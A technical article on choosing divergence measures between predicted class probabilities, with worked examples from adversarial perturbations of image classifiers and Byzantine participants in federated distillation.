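# Measuring the difference between predicted class probabilities in adversarial machine learning

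## Predicted probabilities and the two tasks that compare them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. Much of it concerns classifiers, programs that assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers output a probability for every class. Attackers who want to disturb those probabilities and defenders who want to detect the disturbance both need a single number that measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. There are many such measures, and the choice among them matters. Gibbs and Su (2002) reviewed ten in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* and gave examples in which how fast one distribution approaches another depends strongly on the measure.

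### Logits, softmax and temperature

A neural network that sorts inputs into K classes first computes K unbounded scores, the logits, written z_1 to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The result is a class-probability vector, which has K non-negative entries that sum to 1. For instance, logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 have exponentials of about 7, 2 and 1, so softmax gives p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the running example from here on. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, here class 1. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor and leaves p unchanged. The probabilities therefore determine the gaps between logits (about 1.25 between classes 1 and 2) but not their overall level.

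Dividing all the logits by a positive number τ, the temperature, before applying softmax makes the probabilities more even or more concentrated. At τ = 2 the example becomes (0.52, 0.28, 0.20), and at τ = 0.5 it becomes (0.91, 0.07, 0.02). The order of the classes never changes, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, so the predicted class stays the same. Very high temperatures bring the probabilities close to equal, and very low ones bring the top class's probability close to 1. Raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to 1 has the same effect, so the logits aren't needed.

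Temperature is commonly used in calibration and distillation. Neural networks are often overconfident, giving the top class more probability than their accuracy warrants, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularised fitting a temperature to correct this. In distillation, one model learns to reproduce another's predictions. A temperature above 1 enlarges the small probabilities of the lower-ranked classes, and these probabilities carry information about which classes resemble each other.

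Temperature also complicates comparisons between predictions. The vectors (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) differ by 0.50 in their first entry. Softening both at τ = 2 reduces this gap to 0.24 without changing how either model ranks the classes. A threshold for "too far apart" therefore only makes sense at a stated temperature.

### The probability simplex

The probability simplex is the set of all class-probability vectors for a given number of classes. With three classes, it is a filled equilateral triangle with one corner per class. Each corner represents probability 1 for its class, and the centre is the vector (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A class has zero probability on the side opposite its corner, and its probability grows in proportion to the distance from that side. With class 1 at the top, the example p sits seven tenths of the way up from the base, a little towards the class 2 corner.

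Three lines from the centre to the midpoints of the sides divide the triangle into equal regions, one per predicted class. Changing the temperature moves p along a curve between the centre and the top corner that stays in the region of class 1. An attacker usually wants to move the prediction across one of the lines.

Apart from rounding error, softmax never produces an exact zero from finite logits, so genuine predictions lie strictly inside the triangle. But someone who can send any vector can choose a corner.

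### Moving a prediction by changing the input

An adversarial perturbation is a small, bounded change to an input, chosen to alter a model's prediction. For images, the usual bound is the ℓ∞ ball, which means that no pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount ε. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats the attack as the problem of finding the allowed change that maximises the loss. The loss is the quantity that ordinary training minimises, typically the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. If class 1 is correct and has probability 0.70, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36.

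The standard search method is projected gradient ascent. (The literature mostly calls it projected gradient descent, or PGD, since climbing a loss is the same as descending its negative.) It needs access to the model's parameters and works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the allowed distance of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the chosen quantity with respect to the input. Its sign tells, for each pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the quantity.
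3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises it.
4. Pull any pixel that has gone beyond ε back to the limit, then return to step 2 until the steps run out.

Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from 100,000 random points around individual test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. So the search is fairly dependable once the quantity to maximize is fixed. The experiment does not show that cross-entropy is the best choice, and choosing a different quantity changes the loss landscape.

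Cross-entropy compares a prediction with the correct label. The attacker can instead compare the prediction on the changed input with the prediction on the original, which requires no label. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) uses this comparison in a training method called TRADES, which searches for the perturbation that changes the prediction most, then adjusts the model to reduce that change. The search starts from a tiny random displacement because the difference is zero at the original input, its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and gives no direction. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, ε was 0.031 and the search took ten steps of 0.007 each. Ten steps in the same direction would change a pixel by 0.07, more than twice the limit, so step 4 is needed.

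### Judging predictions from many participants

Federated learning lets several participants, such as hospitals or phone owners, train a model together while each keeps its own data private. In the original scheme, every participant trains a copy of the model and sends its parameters to a server, which averages them. In federated distillation, participants send predictions instead of parameters. *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Freire, Andrade and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, lists several advantages: participants can use different model architectures, predictions reveal somewhat less about private data than parameters do, and the amount of data sent depends on the number of shared inputs and classes instead of the size of the model. With 10,000 shared images and ten classes, a participant sends 100,000 numbers, whereas even a modest image network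 has millions of parameters.

The earliest version averaged the participants' logits class by class. According to *TallyTrain* (2026), the 2019 method FedMD introduced a shared public dataset on which every participant makes predictions. These predictions can be compared because they are made on the same inputs.

Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Who to Trust?*, describe one round in five steps:

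1. Each participant trains on its own labelled data.
2. Each participant computes a class-probability vector for every input in the unlabelled public dataset.
3. The participants send these vectors to the server.
4. The server combines the vectors for each input, in the simplest case by averaging them.
5. The server returns the combined vectors, and the participants train on them as targets.

*On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) examines the variant FedDistill, in which the server trains its own model on the combined vectors and sends out that model's parameters at the start of the next round.

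A Byzantine participant is one who may send arbitrary predictions, alone or in collusion with others. Roux and colleagues allow Byzantine participants to see the honest predictions before choosing their own, and to send any vector in the probability simplex. They also assume that Byzantine participants make up a share α of the total, with α below one half, and cannot change identity between rounds.

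Suppose the honest vectors for some input average to p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and every Byzantine participant sends (0, 1, 0). With four Byzantine participants out of twenty, the overall average is (0.56, 0.36, 0.08), and class 1 still has the highest probability. With nine out of twenty, the average is (0.385, 0.560, 0.055), so class 2 has the highest probability and the server learns the wrong class.

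The straight-line distance between two class-probability vectors is at most √2, the distance between two corners of the simplex, so Byzantine participants can shift the average on any input by at most √2 times α. Parameters have no such limit, and under plain parameter averaging a single Byzantine participant can set the shared model to anything. Roux and colleagues observed this difference on CINIC-10, another ten-class image dataset. Parameter averaging collapsed when 10% of participants sent random noise, while FedDistill lost only a little accuracy when 45% of them all sent the same randomly chosen label for each input. Both attacks were crude, and the same paper constructs stronger ones.

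The server's operator wants to find the Byzantine participants and discount them, and some published defences do so by scoring each participant's distance from the rest. But distance alone does not prove malice, because an honest participant's private data may contain no examples of certain classes, a case that Kovalchuk and colleagues consider. The participant can only guess on public inputs from those classes, and its guesses can be badly misleading. Roux and colleagues avoid this problem by giving all participants similar data, reasoning that dissimilar data cause serious trouble even without an attacker. Freire and colleagues found that few studies in the field evaluate robustness.

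### Conventions, and the properties that separate the measures

Below, p is the reference vector (the prediction on the original input, or the consensus of the participants), q is the vector under comparison, and D(p, q) is the measured difference. Logarithms are natural. KL divergence is KL(p‖q), the sum over classes of p_i ln(p_i/q_i). Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences |p_i − q_i|, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Gibbs and Su use the same definition and warn that some authors double it. Squared error is the sum of the squared differences, not divided by the number of classes.

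The choice of measure can change which of two predictions counts as further from p. The prediction (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) changes the predicted class and has a total variation distance of 0.30 from p, while (0.70, 0.299, 0.001) keeps the predicted class and has a distance of about 0.10. KL divergence reverses the order, with 0.21 for the first and 0.38 for the second, because it gives heavy weight to the fall in class 3's probability from 0.10 to 0.001.

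A divergence is a measure that is never negative and is zero only when the two vectors are equal. Checking only whether the predicted classes agree does not give a divergence, because the result is zero between p and (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) even though the vectors differ. A Byzantine participant could therefore weaken the consensus unnoticed by changing its probabilities without changing its predicted class.

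A measure D is symmetric if D(p, q) = D(q, p). An attacker has an obvious reference, the original prediction, and can try an asymmetric measure in both orders. When the server's operator compares two participants, neither is the reference, so an asymmetric measure gives two scores instead of the one the operator wants.

The triangle inequality requires that D(p, r) is at most D(p, q) + D(q, r) for any vectors p, q and r. A divergence that is symmetric and satisfies this inequality is a metric. Squared error is symmetric but is not a metric, because it is 2 between (1, 0) and (0, 1) but only 0.5 from each of them to the midpoint (0.5, 0.5). Gradient ascent does not need the triangle inequality, but a server can use it to make fewer comparisons. If every participant lies within a distance d of some central vector, no two participants are more than 2d apart. For twenty participants, the server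 can therefore bound every pairwise distance with 20 comparisons to the centre instead of 190 comparisons between pairs.

Boundedness matters when scores are averaged over many inputs. If D never exceeds 1, a single input out of 1,000 adds at most 0.001 to a participant's mean score. Under an unbounded measure, one confident mistake can outweigh the other 999 predictions, which is desirable if the mistake was an attack but unfair if it was an accident. A bound can also be a problem for the attacker, because the gradient may shrink as D approaches its maximum.

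Zero probabilities are a special case of the same problem. By the usual convention, which Gibbs and Su follow, a class with p_i = 0 adds nothing to KL(p‖q), while a class with q_i = 0 and p_i above zero makes it infinite. A Byzantine participant can cause this by sending a corner of the simplex, where every class but one has probability zero. Programmers can avoid the infinity by replacing zeros with a tiny floor, but the score then depends partly on the floor. With p_i = 0.10, a floor of one in a million gives that class a term of 1.15, and a floor of one in a trillion gives it 2.53.

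Smoothness matters for the attacker, who needs gradients, but not for a server that only computes scores. The absolute differences in total variation have a kink wherever p_i = q_i. An attack that starts at the original input starts at such a kink, because the two predictions are identical there.

The last property is whether a measure treats every pair of classes as equally different. Total variation and squared error do, so they give the same value whether 0.30 of probability moves from class 1 to class 2 or from class 1 to class 3. If the three classes are "lorry", "van" and "cat", moving probability from "lorry" to "cat" is the stranger error. It may do more harm when an attacker causes it, and may be stronger evidence of malice when a participant reports it. Measures such as the Wasserstein distance can separate the two cases, but someone must first specify how far apart the classes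 are.

Researchers choose different combinations of these properties, and their choices fall into three groups. Some use KL divergence, which fits the way classifiers learn. Others use a bounded distance such as total variation, so that no single class or input can dominate. The rest use squared error, a margin between logits, or a cost that depends on which classes the model confuses, none of which is a statistical distance between distributions. These groups overlap. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, showed that training on KL divergence comes close to matching logits at high temperatures, and to matching only the predicted labels at low ones.

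## The case for KL divergence

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, also called relative entropy, is the usual measure in distillation and in training methods such as TRADES. Its users argue that logarithms are a natural scale for comparing two predictions because classifiers are already trained to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability they give the correct class. They add that KL divergence has an exact statistical meaning, is additive over independent observations and has a simple gradient.

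Written out, the sum over classes is

KL(p‖q) = p_1 ln(p_1/q_1) + … + p_K ln(p_K/q_K)

Each term compares the two probabilities of one class as a ratio, and the factor p_i gives the most weight to classes that are likely under the reference. For p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and q = (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), the terms are 0.39, −0.18 and 0, which add up to 0.21.

KL divergence is never negative, even though individual terms in its sum can be. This follows because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q_i/p_i, multiplying by p_i and summing over the classes with p_i above zero shows that −KL(p‖q) is at most the sum of q_i − p_i over those classes. That sum is at most zero, because the p_i add up to 1 and the q_i to no more than 1. The divergence is zero only when q = p.

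### The link to the training loss

Splitting the logarithm of each ratio gives

KL(p‖q) = H(p, q) − H(p)

Here H(p, q) = −Σ p_i ln q_i is the cross-entropy of q with p as a "soft" label, and H(p) = −Σ p_i ln p_i is the entropy of p, which is larger when p is more even. Both sums are over all classes. In the example, the KL divergence is 1.01 − 0.80 = 0.21. An ordinary label is a corner of the simplex, such as (1, 0, 0). Its entropy is zero, so KL divergence reduces to −ln q_1, the usual training loss.

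Suppose a classifier cannot distinguish the photographs in some group, and 70% of them belong to class 1, 20% to class 2 and 10% to class 3. Call these frequencies p. If the classifier outputs the probabilities q for every photograph in the group, its average cross-entropy loss is H(p, q) = 0.80 + KL(p‖q), which reaches its minimum of 0.80 only when q = p. KL divergence is therefore the avoidable part of the loss, and training a classifier on cross-entropy already minimises its KL divergence from the true class frequencies.

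The same identity applies to an attacker maximising KL(p‖q). When p is the prediction on the original input, H(p) is constant, so this is equivalent to maximising the cross-entropy with p as the label.

### Independent observations and Stein's lemma

When two observations are independent, the KL divergence between their joint distributions is the sum of the separate divergences, because joint probabilities are products and the logarithm turns products into sums. The KL divergence between p and q is 0.21 for one draw and 0.42 for two. Total variation does not add in this way, and is 0.30 for one draw and 0.39 for two.

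Additivity leads to Stein's lemma. Suppose a tester sees n classes, all drawn independently from p or all from q, and must guess which distribution they came from. If the probability of wrongly guessing q is capped at, say, one in a thousand, the smallest achievable probability of wrongly guessing p shrinks roughly as exp(−n KL(p‖q)). Lami (2025), in *A doubly composite Chernoff-Stein lemma and its applications*, calls this rate of decay the Stein exponent.

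The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I* (2016) prove that the rate is achievable with a simple test:

1. For each draw, take ln(p_i/q_i) for the class i that came up, and average these values over all n draws.
2. With many draws, the average approaches KL(p‖q) if p is true and −KL(q‖p) if q is true. In the example these are 0.21 and −0.23.
3. Guess p if the average exceeds KL(p‖q) − δ, where δ is a small margin. If p is true, the probability of passing this threshold approaches 1.
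4. Every sequence that passes is at least exp(n(KL(p‖q) − δ)) times as probable under p as under q. The passing sequences have a total probability of at most 1 under p, so under q their total is at most exp(−n(KL(p‖q) − δ)).

The notes also prove that no test achieves a faster rate. They derive a rule of thumb for the number of draws, which is the logarithm of one over the tolerated error, divided by the KL divergence. In the example, the tester needs at least about 440 draws to reduce the chance of wrongly guessing p to 10⁻⁴⁰. KL divergence determines the fastest rate only when the tester accepts a fixed probability of the other error. If both errors must shrink exponentially, making one shrink faster makes the other shrink more slowly, and KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) are the two ends of the range of possible rates.

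A more serious limit is that Stein's lemma describes a tester who sees only sampled classes and has to infer the probabilities behind them. The server in federated distillation receives the probabilities themselves and can tell 0.70 from 0.69 at once, but it doesn't know whether the sender is honest. To apply the lemma to that question, the server would need to know how often honest and Byzantine participants send each possible vector, and p and q do not contain this information. By the rule of thumb, a divergence of 0.21 corresponds to about 66 draws for a one-in-a-million error, but this doesn't mean that 66 public inputs would expose an attacker.

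A participant's errors are not independent either, since they all come from one model trained on one dataset. Lami extends the lemma to correlated observations. The exponent then depends on the KL divergence between the distributions of whole sequences, divided by the number of observations, and in general this can't be reduced to a formula for a single observation. A server can still sum the KL divergences over its public inputs and use the total as a score, but the total isn't an error exponent.

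The statistical reading holds when the tester sees only sampled classes, even if the opponent can switch distributions between draws. According to earlier results that Lami lists, if the opponent must choose each distribution from a closed convex set, the exponent is the smallest KL divergence from p to any member of the set. For example, if the opponent must keep the probability of class 1 at or below 0.40, the hardest choice to detect is (0.40, 0.40, 0.20), with a divergence of 0.18. Varying the distribution from draw to draw does not lower the exponent.

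### The two directions

KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) are generally different, sometimes by a lot. With p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10):

| q | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| (0.70, 0.299, 0.001) | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| (0.70, 0.30, 0) | infinite | 0.12 |
| (0, 1, 0) | infinite | 1.61 |

Stein's lemma explains why KL(p‖q) is infinite when q gives zero probability to a class that p allows. If q excludes class 3, a single draw of class 3 proves that q is false. When the draws come from q instead, they can't prove that p is false. They never include class 3, but ten draws from p also miss it 35% of the time, so the evidence against p builds up slowly and KL(q‖p) stays finite. If p has no zeros, KL(q‖p) is at most minus the logarithm of p's smallest entry, which is 2.30 here.

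KL(q‖p) is larger than KL(p‖q) when q raises the probability of a class that p almost excludes. With p = (0.899, 0.100, 0.001) and q = (0.800, 0.100, 0.100), KL(p‖q) is 0.10 and KL(q‖p) is 0.37. An attacker or a server's operator who picks a direction is therefore deciding whether the loss of a plausible class or the appearance of an implausible one should count more.

### Clipping and smoothing

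Clipping replaces zeros with a small floor, which makes KL(p‖q) finite but dependent on the floor. For q = (0.70, 0.30, 0), a floor of one in a million gives a divergence of 1.07, and each tenfold reduction in the floor adds 0.10 × ln 10, or 0.23.

Smoothing mixes q with the uniform vector, replacing each q_i with (1 − λ)q_i + λ/K. Every entry is then at least λ/K, so KL(p‖q) cannot exceed ln(K/λ). But the choice of λ can change the ranking. With λ = 0.01, the divergence of (0.70, 0.30, 0) from p is 0.26, more than the 0.21 for (0.40, 0.50, 0.10). With λ = 0.10, the first divergence falls to 0.06 and the second remains 0.21. Smoothing q alone also gives an exact copy of p a small nonzero divergence, which is 0.004 at λ = 0.10. Smoothing both vectors removes this error.

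Raising the temperature does not help with exact zeros, since zero to any positive power is still zero.

### Gradients in logits

Gradient-based attacks and training both require the gradient of KL(p‖q) with respect to the logits. Let a_i be the logits of p and b_i those of q.

Only the cross-entropy part depends on q. Since ln q_i = b_i − ln(exp(b_1) + … + exp(b_K)) and the entries of p sum to 1, the cross-entropy equals ln(exp(b_1) + … + exp(b_K)) − Σ p_i b_i. Differentiating the logarithm with respect to b_j gives q_j, and differentiating the sum gives p_j. Therefore

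∂KL/∂b_j = q_j − p_j

For q = (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), the gradient is (−0.30, 0.30, 0). Training would raise the logit of class 1 and lower that of class 2, and an attack would do the reverse. No component of the gradient can exceed 1 in absolute value, although KL(p‖q) has no upper limit.

The gradient for p takes one more step. The derivative of KL(p‖q) with respect to p_j is ln(p_j/q_j) + 1. Raising a_j increases p_j at the rate p_j(1 − p_j) and decreases every other p_k at the rate p_j p_k. Combining these by the chain rule cancels the 1s and leaves differences between log ratios. The normalising constants of the softmax cancel too, so that

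∂KL/∂a_j = Σ_k p_j p_k [(a_j − a_k) − (b_j − b_k)]

This is a weighted sum of logit differences. Each term is the difference between two classes' logit gap in p and their logit gap in q, weighted by the product of their probabilities in p. In the example, the gradient is (0.25, −0.22, −0.02). Unlike q_j − p_j, it is unbounded, because a logit gap can be arbitrarily large.

The two formulas give an attacker very different gradients. Suppose the attack has already moved the prediction to q = (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). Maximising KL(p‖q) still gives a strong gradient of (−0.69, 0.78, −0.09). Maximising KL(q‖p) gives a gradient of only (−0.06, 0.10, −0.04), because with the changing prediction in the first position, the weights are q_j q_k, and at least one factor in each is tiny.

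### KL divergence as squared error plus cross-entropy

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, combined the two gradients into a theorem. For gradient-based training, KL(p‖q) is equivalent to the sum of two losses:

- **Weighted squared error:** ¼ Σ_j Σ_k w_jk [(a_j − a_k) − (b_j − b_k)]², where w_jk = p_j p_k. The weights and the logits of q count as constants during differentiation.
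- **Cross-entropy with soft labels:** −Σ_j p_j ln q_j, where p counts as a constant.

We can prove the equivalence by differentiating both losses. The squared error depends only on the logits of p. Each pair of classes appears twice in the double sum, and differentiating the square gives another factor of 2. These two factors cancel the ¼ and give the formula for ∂KL/∂a_j. The cross-entropy depends only on the logits of q, and its derivative is q_j − p_j. The gradients match, but the values differ. In the running example, the two losses add up to 1.18, while KL(p‖q) is 0.21. The program must recompute the "constants" after every training step.

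When the first argument is fixed, as in distillation, where p comes from a finished teacher model, the theorem implies that only the cross-entropy trains the student. The squared error has zero gradient because the teacher's logits are fixed and the theorem treats the logits of q as constants in that term. In adversarial training, p and q can both come from the model being trained, and then both terms contribute to the gradient.

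### Objections and replies

Users of KL divergence defend its asymmetry on the grounds that most comparisons have a reference, either the original prediction or the consensus, and that the two directions measure different things. When there is no reference, such as when comparing two participants, they can add the two directions, which gives 0.44 in the running example. The sum is symmetric, but it is infinite whenever either direction is.

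Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, criticize asymmetry for a different reason, which is that the squared-error part of the loss does not train the student in distillation. They changed the loss so that it does. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the accuracy of a small student network rose from 71.03% to 71.60%. This modest gain does not mean that ordinary KL divergence has the wrong target, because the cross-entropy alone is already lowest at q = p. They also warn that the weights p_j p_k can mislead training when p is wrong, as often happens with unusual or difficult images, and replace them with class averages.

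The usual defence of KL divergence being unbounded is that a confident error deserves a heavy penalty and that the gradient q_j − p_j stays bounded. This is convincing for attacks and training, which use gradients, but not for a server that averages the divergences. Suppose a participant has a divergence of 0.01 on each of 999 inputs and sends (0, 1, 0) on one input where the consensus is p. With probabilities floored at one in a trillion, that input adds 21.3 to the sum, more than twice the total from the other 999.

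The server can avoid this by using KL(q‖p), with the participant's vector q first and the consensus p second. If p is the plain average of N vectors including q, each p_i is at least q_i/N, so every log ratio, and therefore the divergence, is at most ln N. With twenty participants the limit is about 3.0, and no clipping is necessary. However, the score changes only slightly when a participant assigns almost no probability to a class that receives moderate probability from the others.

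The objection that KL divergence is too sensitive to tiny probabilities is harder to answer. Part of the answer is that KL(p‖q) weights each log ratio by p_i, so a class with negligible probability in both vectors hardly affects the total. A class whose probability is 0.001 in p and 0.000001 in q adds only 0.007. The sensitivity is limited to classes that are plausible under p and nearly absent from q, which some users want to detect. But for those classes, the divergence is much larger when q_i is 0.000001 than when it is 0.001, and that difference in q_i may not matter in practice.

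A higher temperature can make the imbalance worse, even though it enlarges small probabilities. At τ = 2, the divergence of (0.70, 0.299, 0.001) from p falls from 0.38 to 0.28, while that of (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) falls from 0.21 to 0.05. The first divergence was less than twice the second, and is now more than five times as large.

Experiments with temperature in distillation have also had mixed results. Cui and colleagues trained students on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have many examples and others very few. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased accuracy on the common classes from 64.6% to 66.5% but reduced it on the rarest from 9.5% to 6.5%. The researchers attribute the gain to easier training on classes where the teacher is very confident, and caution that too high a temperature weakens the information about how classes resemble each other.

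## The case for bounded distances: total variation, Hellinger, Jensen–Shannon and Fisher–Rao

Total variation, the Hellinger distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Fisher–Rao distance are all symmetric and have a fixed maximum, unlike KL divergence. All are metrics except the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose square root is a metric. Their users value the fixed maximum because it stops a single class or input from dominating a score. They also value the metric axioms, which support guarantees that KL divergence does not directly give.

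The table compares p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) with q = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), which gives classes 1 and 2 equal probability, and with the corner (0, 1, 0), which a Byzantine participant might send. Sums are over all classes, and m is the midpoint (p + q)/2.

| Measure | Formula | q = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | q = (0, 1, 0) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ Σ\|p_i − q_i\| | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1 |
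| Hellinger distance | √(1 − Σ√(p_i q_i)) | 0.20 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) | 0.038 | 0.42 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Square root of Jensen–Shannon | | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Fisher–Rao distance | 2 arccos(Σ√(p_i q_i)) | 0.56 | 2.21 | π ≈ 3.14 |
| KL(p‖q), for comparison | Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i) | 0.15 | infinite | none |

### Total variation, sets of classes and guessing

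Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to any set of classes. Let A be the set of classes where p_i exceeds q_i. Both vectors sum to 1, so the excess of p over q inside A equals the excess of q over p outside it, and each is half the sum of the absolute differences. No other set gives a larger difference, because removing a class from A loses some of the excess, and adding a class where p_i is at most q_i cannot increase it. In the example, A contains only class 1, and the difference is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25.

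This also makes total variation the advantage of the best guesser in a simple game. A fair coin picks p or q, and a player sees one class drawn from the chosen vector. If the player guesses p whenever the class is in A, the chance of winning is

½ p(A) + ½ (1 − q(A)) = ½ + ½ (p(A) − q(A))

Here p(A) and q(A) are the total probabilities of the classes in A. The player in the example guesses p when the draw is class 1 and q otherwise. This wins 62.5% of the time and loses 37.5%, and the difference, 0.25, is the total variation. Total variation describes a player with only one draw, unlike Stein's lemma, which concerned a tester with many.

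If one person draws a class from p and another draws from q, they can coordinate so that their classes match with probability at most Σ min(p_i, q_i), which is 0.75 here. They then disagree 25% of the time, which is again the total variation.

### The Hellinger and Fisher–Rao distances on a sphere

The Hellinger distance is the straight-line distance between the vectors of square-rooted probabilities, divided by √2, so it satisfies the triangle inequality. (Some authors leave out the division, which makes the maximum √2 instead of 1.) Taking square roots gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. For example, total variation treats a rise from 0 to 0.10 the same as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55, but the first adds 0.05 to the squared Hellinger distance and the second adds only 0.0025.

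The Fisher–Rao distance uses the same square roots but measures along a curve. Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, derive it by mapping the simplex to a sphere:

1. Replace each p_i by z_i = 2√p_i. The squares of the z_i sum to 4, so z lies on a sphere of radius 2, in the part where no coordinate is negative. For three classes, this is an eighth of the sphere.
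2. A small change dp_i moves z_i by dp_i/√p_i, so the squared length of a small step is Σ dp_i²/p_i. This is the step length that Fisher information, a standard measure of how easily samples reveal a change in a distribution, assigns to the change. It counts the same change as larger when the class is rare.
3. The shortest path between two points on a sphere is an arc of a great circle, and its length is the radius times the angle. The cosine of the angle is the dot product of the two z vectors divided by 4, which is Σ√(p_i q_i). The distance is therefore 2 arccos(Σ√(p_i q_i)).

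In the example, the sum is 0.961, the angle is 0.279 radians and the distance is 0.56. Two corners of the simplex are a quarter of a circle apart, so the distance between them is π, the maximum.

The Hellinger distance H is, up to a constant factor, the length of the straight line through the sphere between the same two points. The Fisher–Rao distance equals 2 arccos(1 − H²), so both distances always give the same ranking of predictions by distance from p. They differ only in scale, but the scales are related nonlinearly, which matters when a server averages distances or an attacker follows gradients.

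### Why the square root of Jensen–Shannon is a metric

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences of p and q from their midpoint m, which is (0.575, 0.325, 0.10) in the example. The two KL divergences are 0.041 and 0.036, and their average is 0.038. The average never exceeds ln 2, because m_i is at least half of p_i and half of q_i, so each log ratio is at most ln 2. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) shows that the divergence reaches ln 2 only when no class has positive probability in both vectors.

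The same lecture notes show by example that the Jensen–Shannon divergence can violate the triangle inequality. The divergence between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0.69, but each is only 0.22 from (0.5, 0.5), so the two steps add up to 0.43. With square roots, the direct distance is 0.83 and the two steps add up to 0.93, which satisfies the inequality. Briët and Harremoës (2008), in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, credit Endres and Schindelin with proving that the square root is always a metric. They extend the result by showing that the square root is a straight-line distance in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions.

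*Metric Properties* (2026) contains an integral formula for a related divergence between positive numbers, and the same method gives a short proof here. Let x and y be the two probabilities of one class, and define

L(x, y) = x ln(2x/(x + y)) + y ln(2y/(x + y))

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is half the sum of L(p_i, q_i) over the classes. The key step is the identity

L(x, y) = ∫ (e^(−xs/2) − e^(−ys/2))² ds/s²

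where s runs from 0 to infinity. Both sides are zero when x = y, so it is enough to check that their derivatives with respect to x match. The derivative of the left side is ln(2x/(x + y)). The derivative of the right side is −∫ (e^(−xs) − e^(−(x+y)s/2)) ds/s. By the standard formula ∫ (e^(−as) − e^(−bs)) ds/s = ln(b/a), this is the same logarithm.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is therefore a weighted sum of squared differences between coordinates, with one coordinate e^(−p_i s/2) for each class i and each value of s. Its square root is the straight-line distance between two infinitely long lists of coordinates, and it satisfies the triangle inequality as distance in ordinary space does.

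### The family of f-divergences

Most of these measures belong to a family called the f-divergences. Each member has the form

D_f(p, q) = Σ q_i f(p_i/q_i)

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Writing u for the ratio p_i/q_i, the choice f(u) = u ln u gives KL(p‖q), −ln u gives KL(q‖p), ½|u − 1| gives total variation and 1 − √u gives the squared Hellinger distance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence comes from ½[u ln u − (u + 1) ln((u + 1)/2)]. The Fisher–Rao distance is not itself an f-divergence, but it is an increasing function of the squared Hellinger distance.

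*Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (Matt Shannon, 2020) shows that when two vectors are close, any f-divergence with a smooth f is approximately the KL divergence times the second derivative of f at 1, so the choice of f mainly changes the scale. For both the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the squared Hellinger distance, the factor is ¼. Multiplying their values in the example by 4 gives 0.153 and 0.155, close to the KL divergence of 0.147. Total variation is an exception because its f has a kink at 1. The agreement disappears when the vectors are far apart. At the corner (0, 1, 0), the same rescaling gives 1.69 and 2.21, while KL(p‖q) is infinite.

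The second derivative of f explains why the symmetric f-divergences behave so differently at the extremes. It is 1/u for KL(p‖q) and 1/u² for KL(q‖p). Up to a constant factor, the harmonic mean of the two gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, their geometric mean gives the squared Hellinger distance, and their arithmetic mean gives the sum of the two KL divergences. A harmonic mean is never more than twice the smaller value, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite even when KL divergence is infinite in both directions. An arithmetic mean is at least half the larger value, so the sum of the KL divergences is infinite whenever either of them is.

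All f-divergences obey the data-processing inequality. If someone draws a class from p or q and then processes it without knowing which vector it came from, for example by merging labels or changing some at random, the divergence between the two resulting distributions is no larger than the original. This holds for merging classes 1 and 2 because the new ratio (p_1 + p_2)/(q_1 + q_2) is the average of the old ratios weighted by q_1 and q_2, and a convex function of an average is at most the average of its values. Random relabelling amounts to splitting each class into parts with the same ratio, which leaves the divergence unchanged, and then merging parts.

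If classes 1 and 2 are "lorry" and "van", merging them into "vehicle" turns both p and q into (0.90, 0.10), and every f-divergence falls to zero. Merging classes 2 and 3 instead reduces KL divergence from 0.147 to 0.127 but leaves total variation at 0.25, because the best guesser does not need to tell those two classes apart. Smoothing with the uniform vector is also a form of random relabelling, and it multiplies total variation by 1 − λ.

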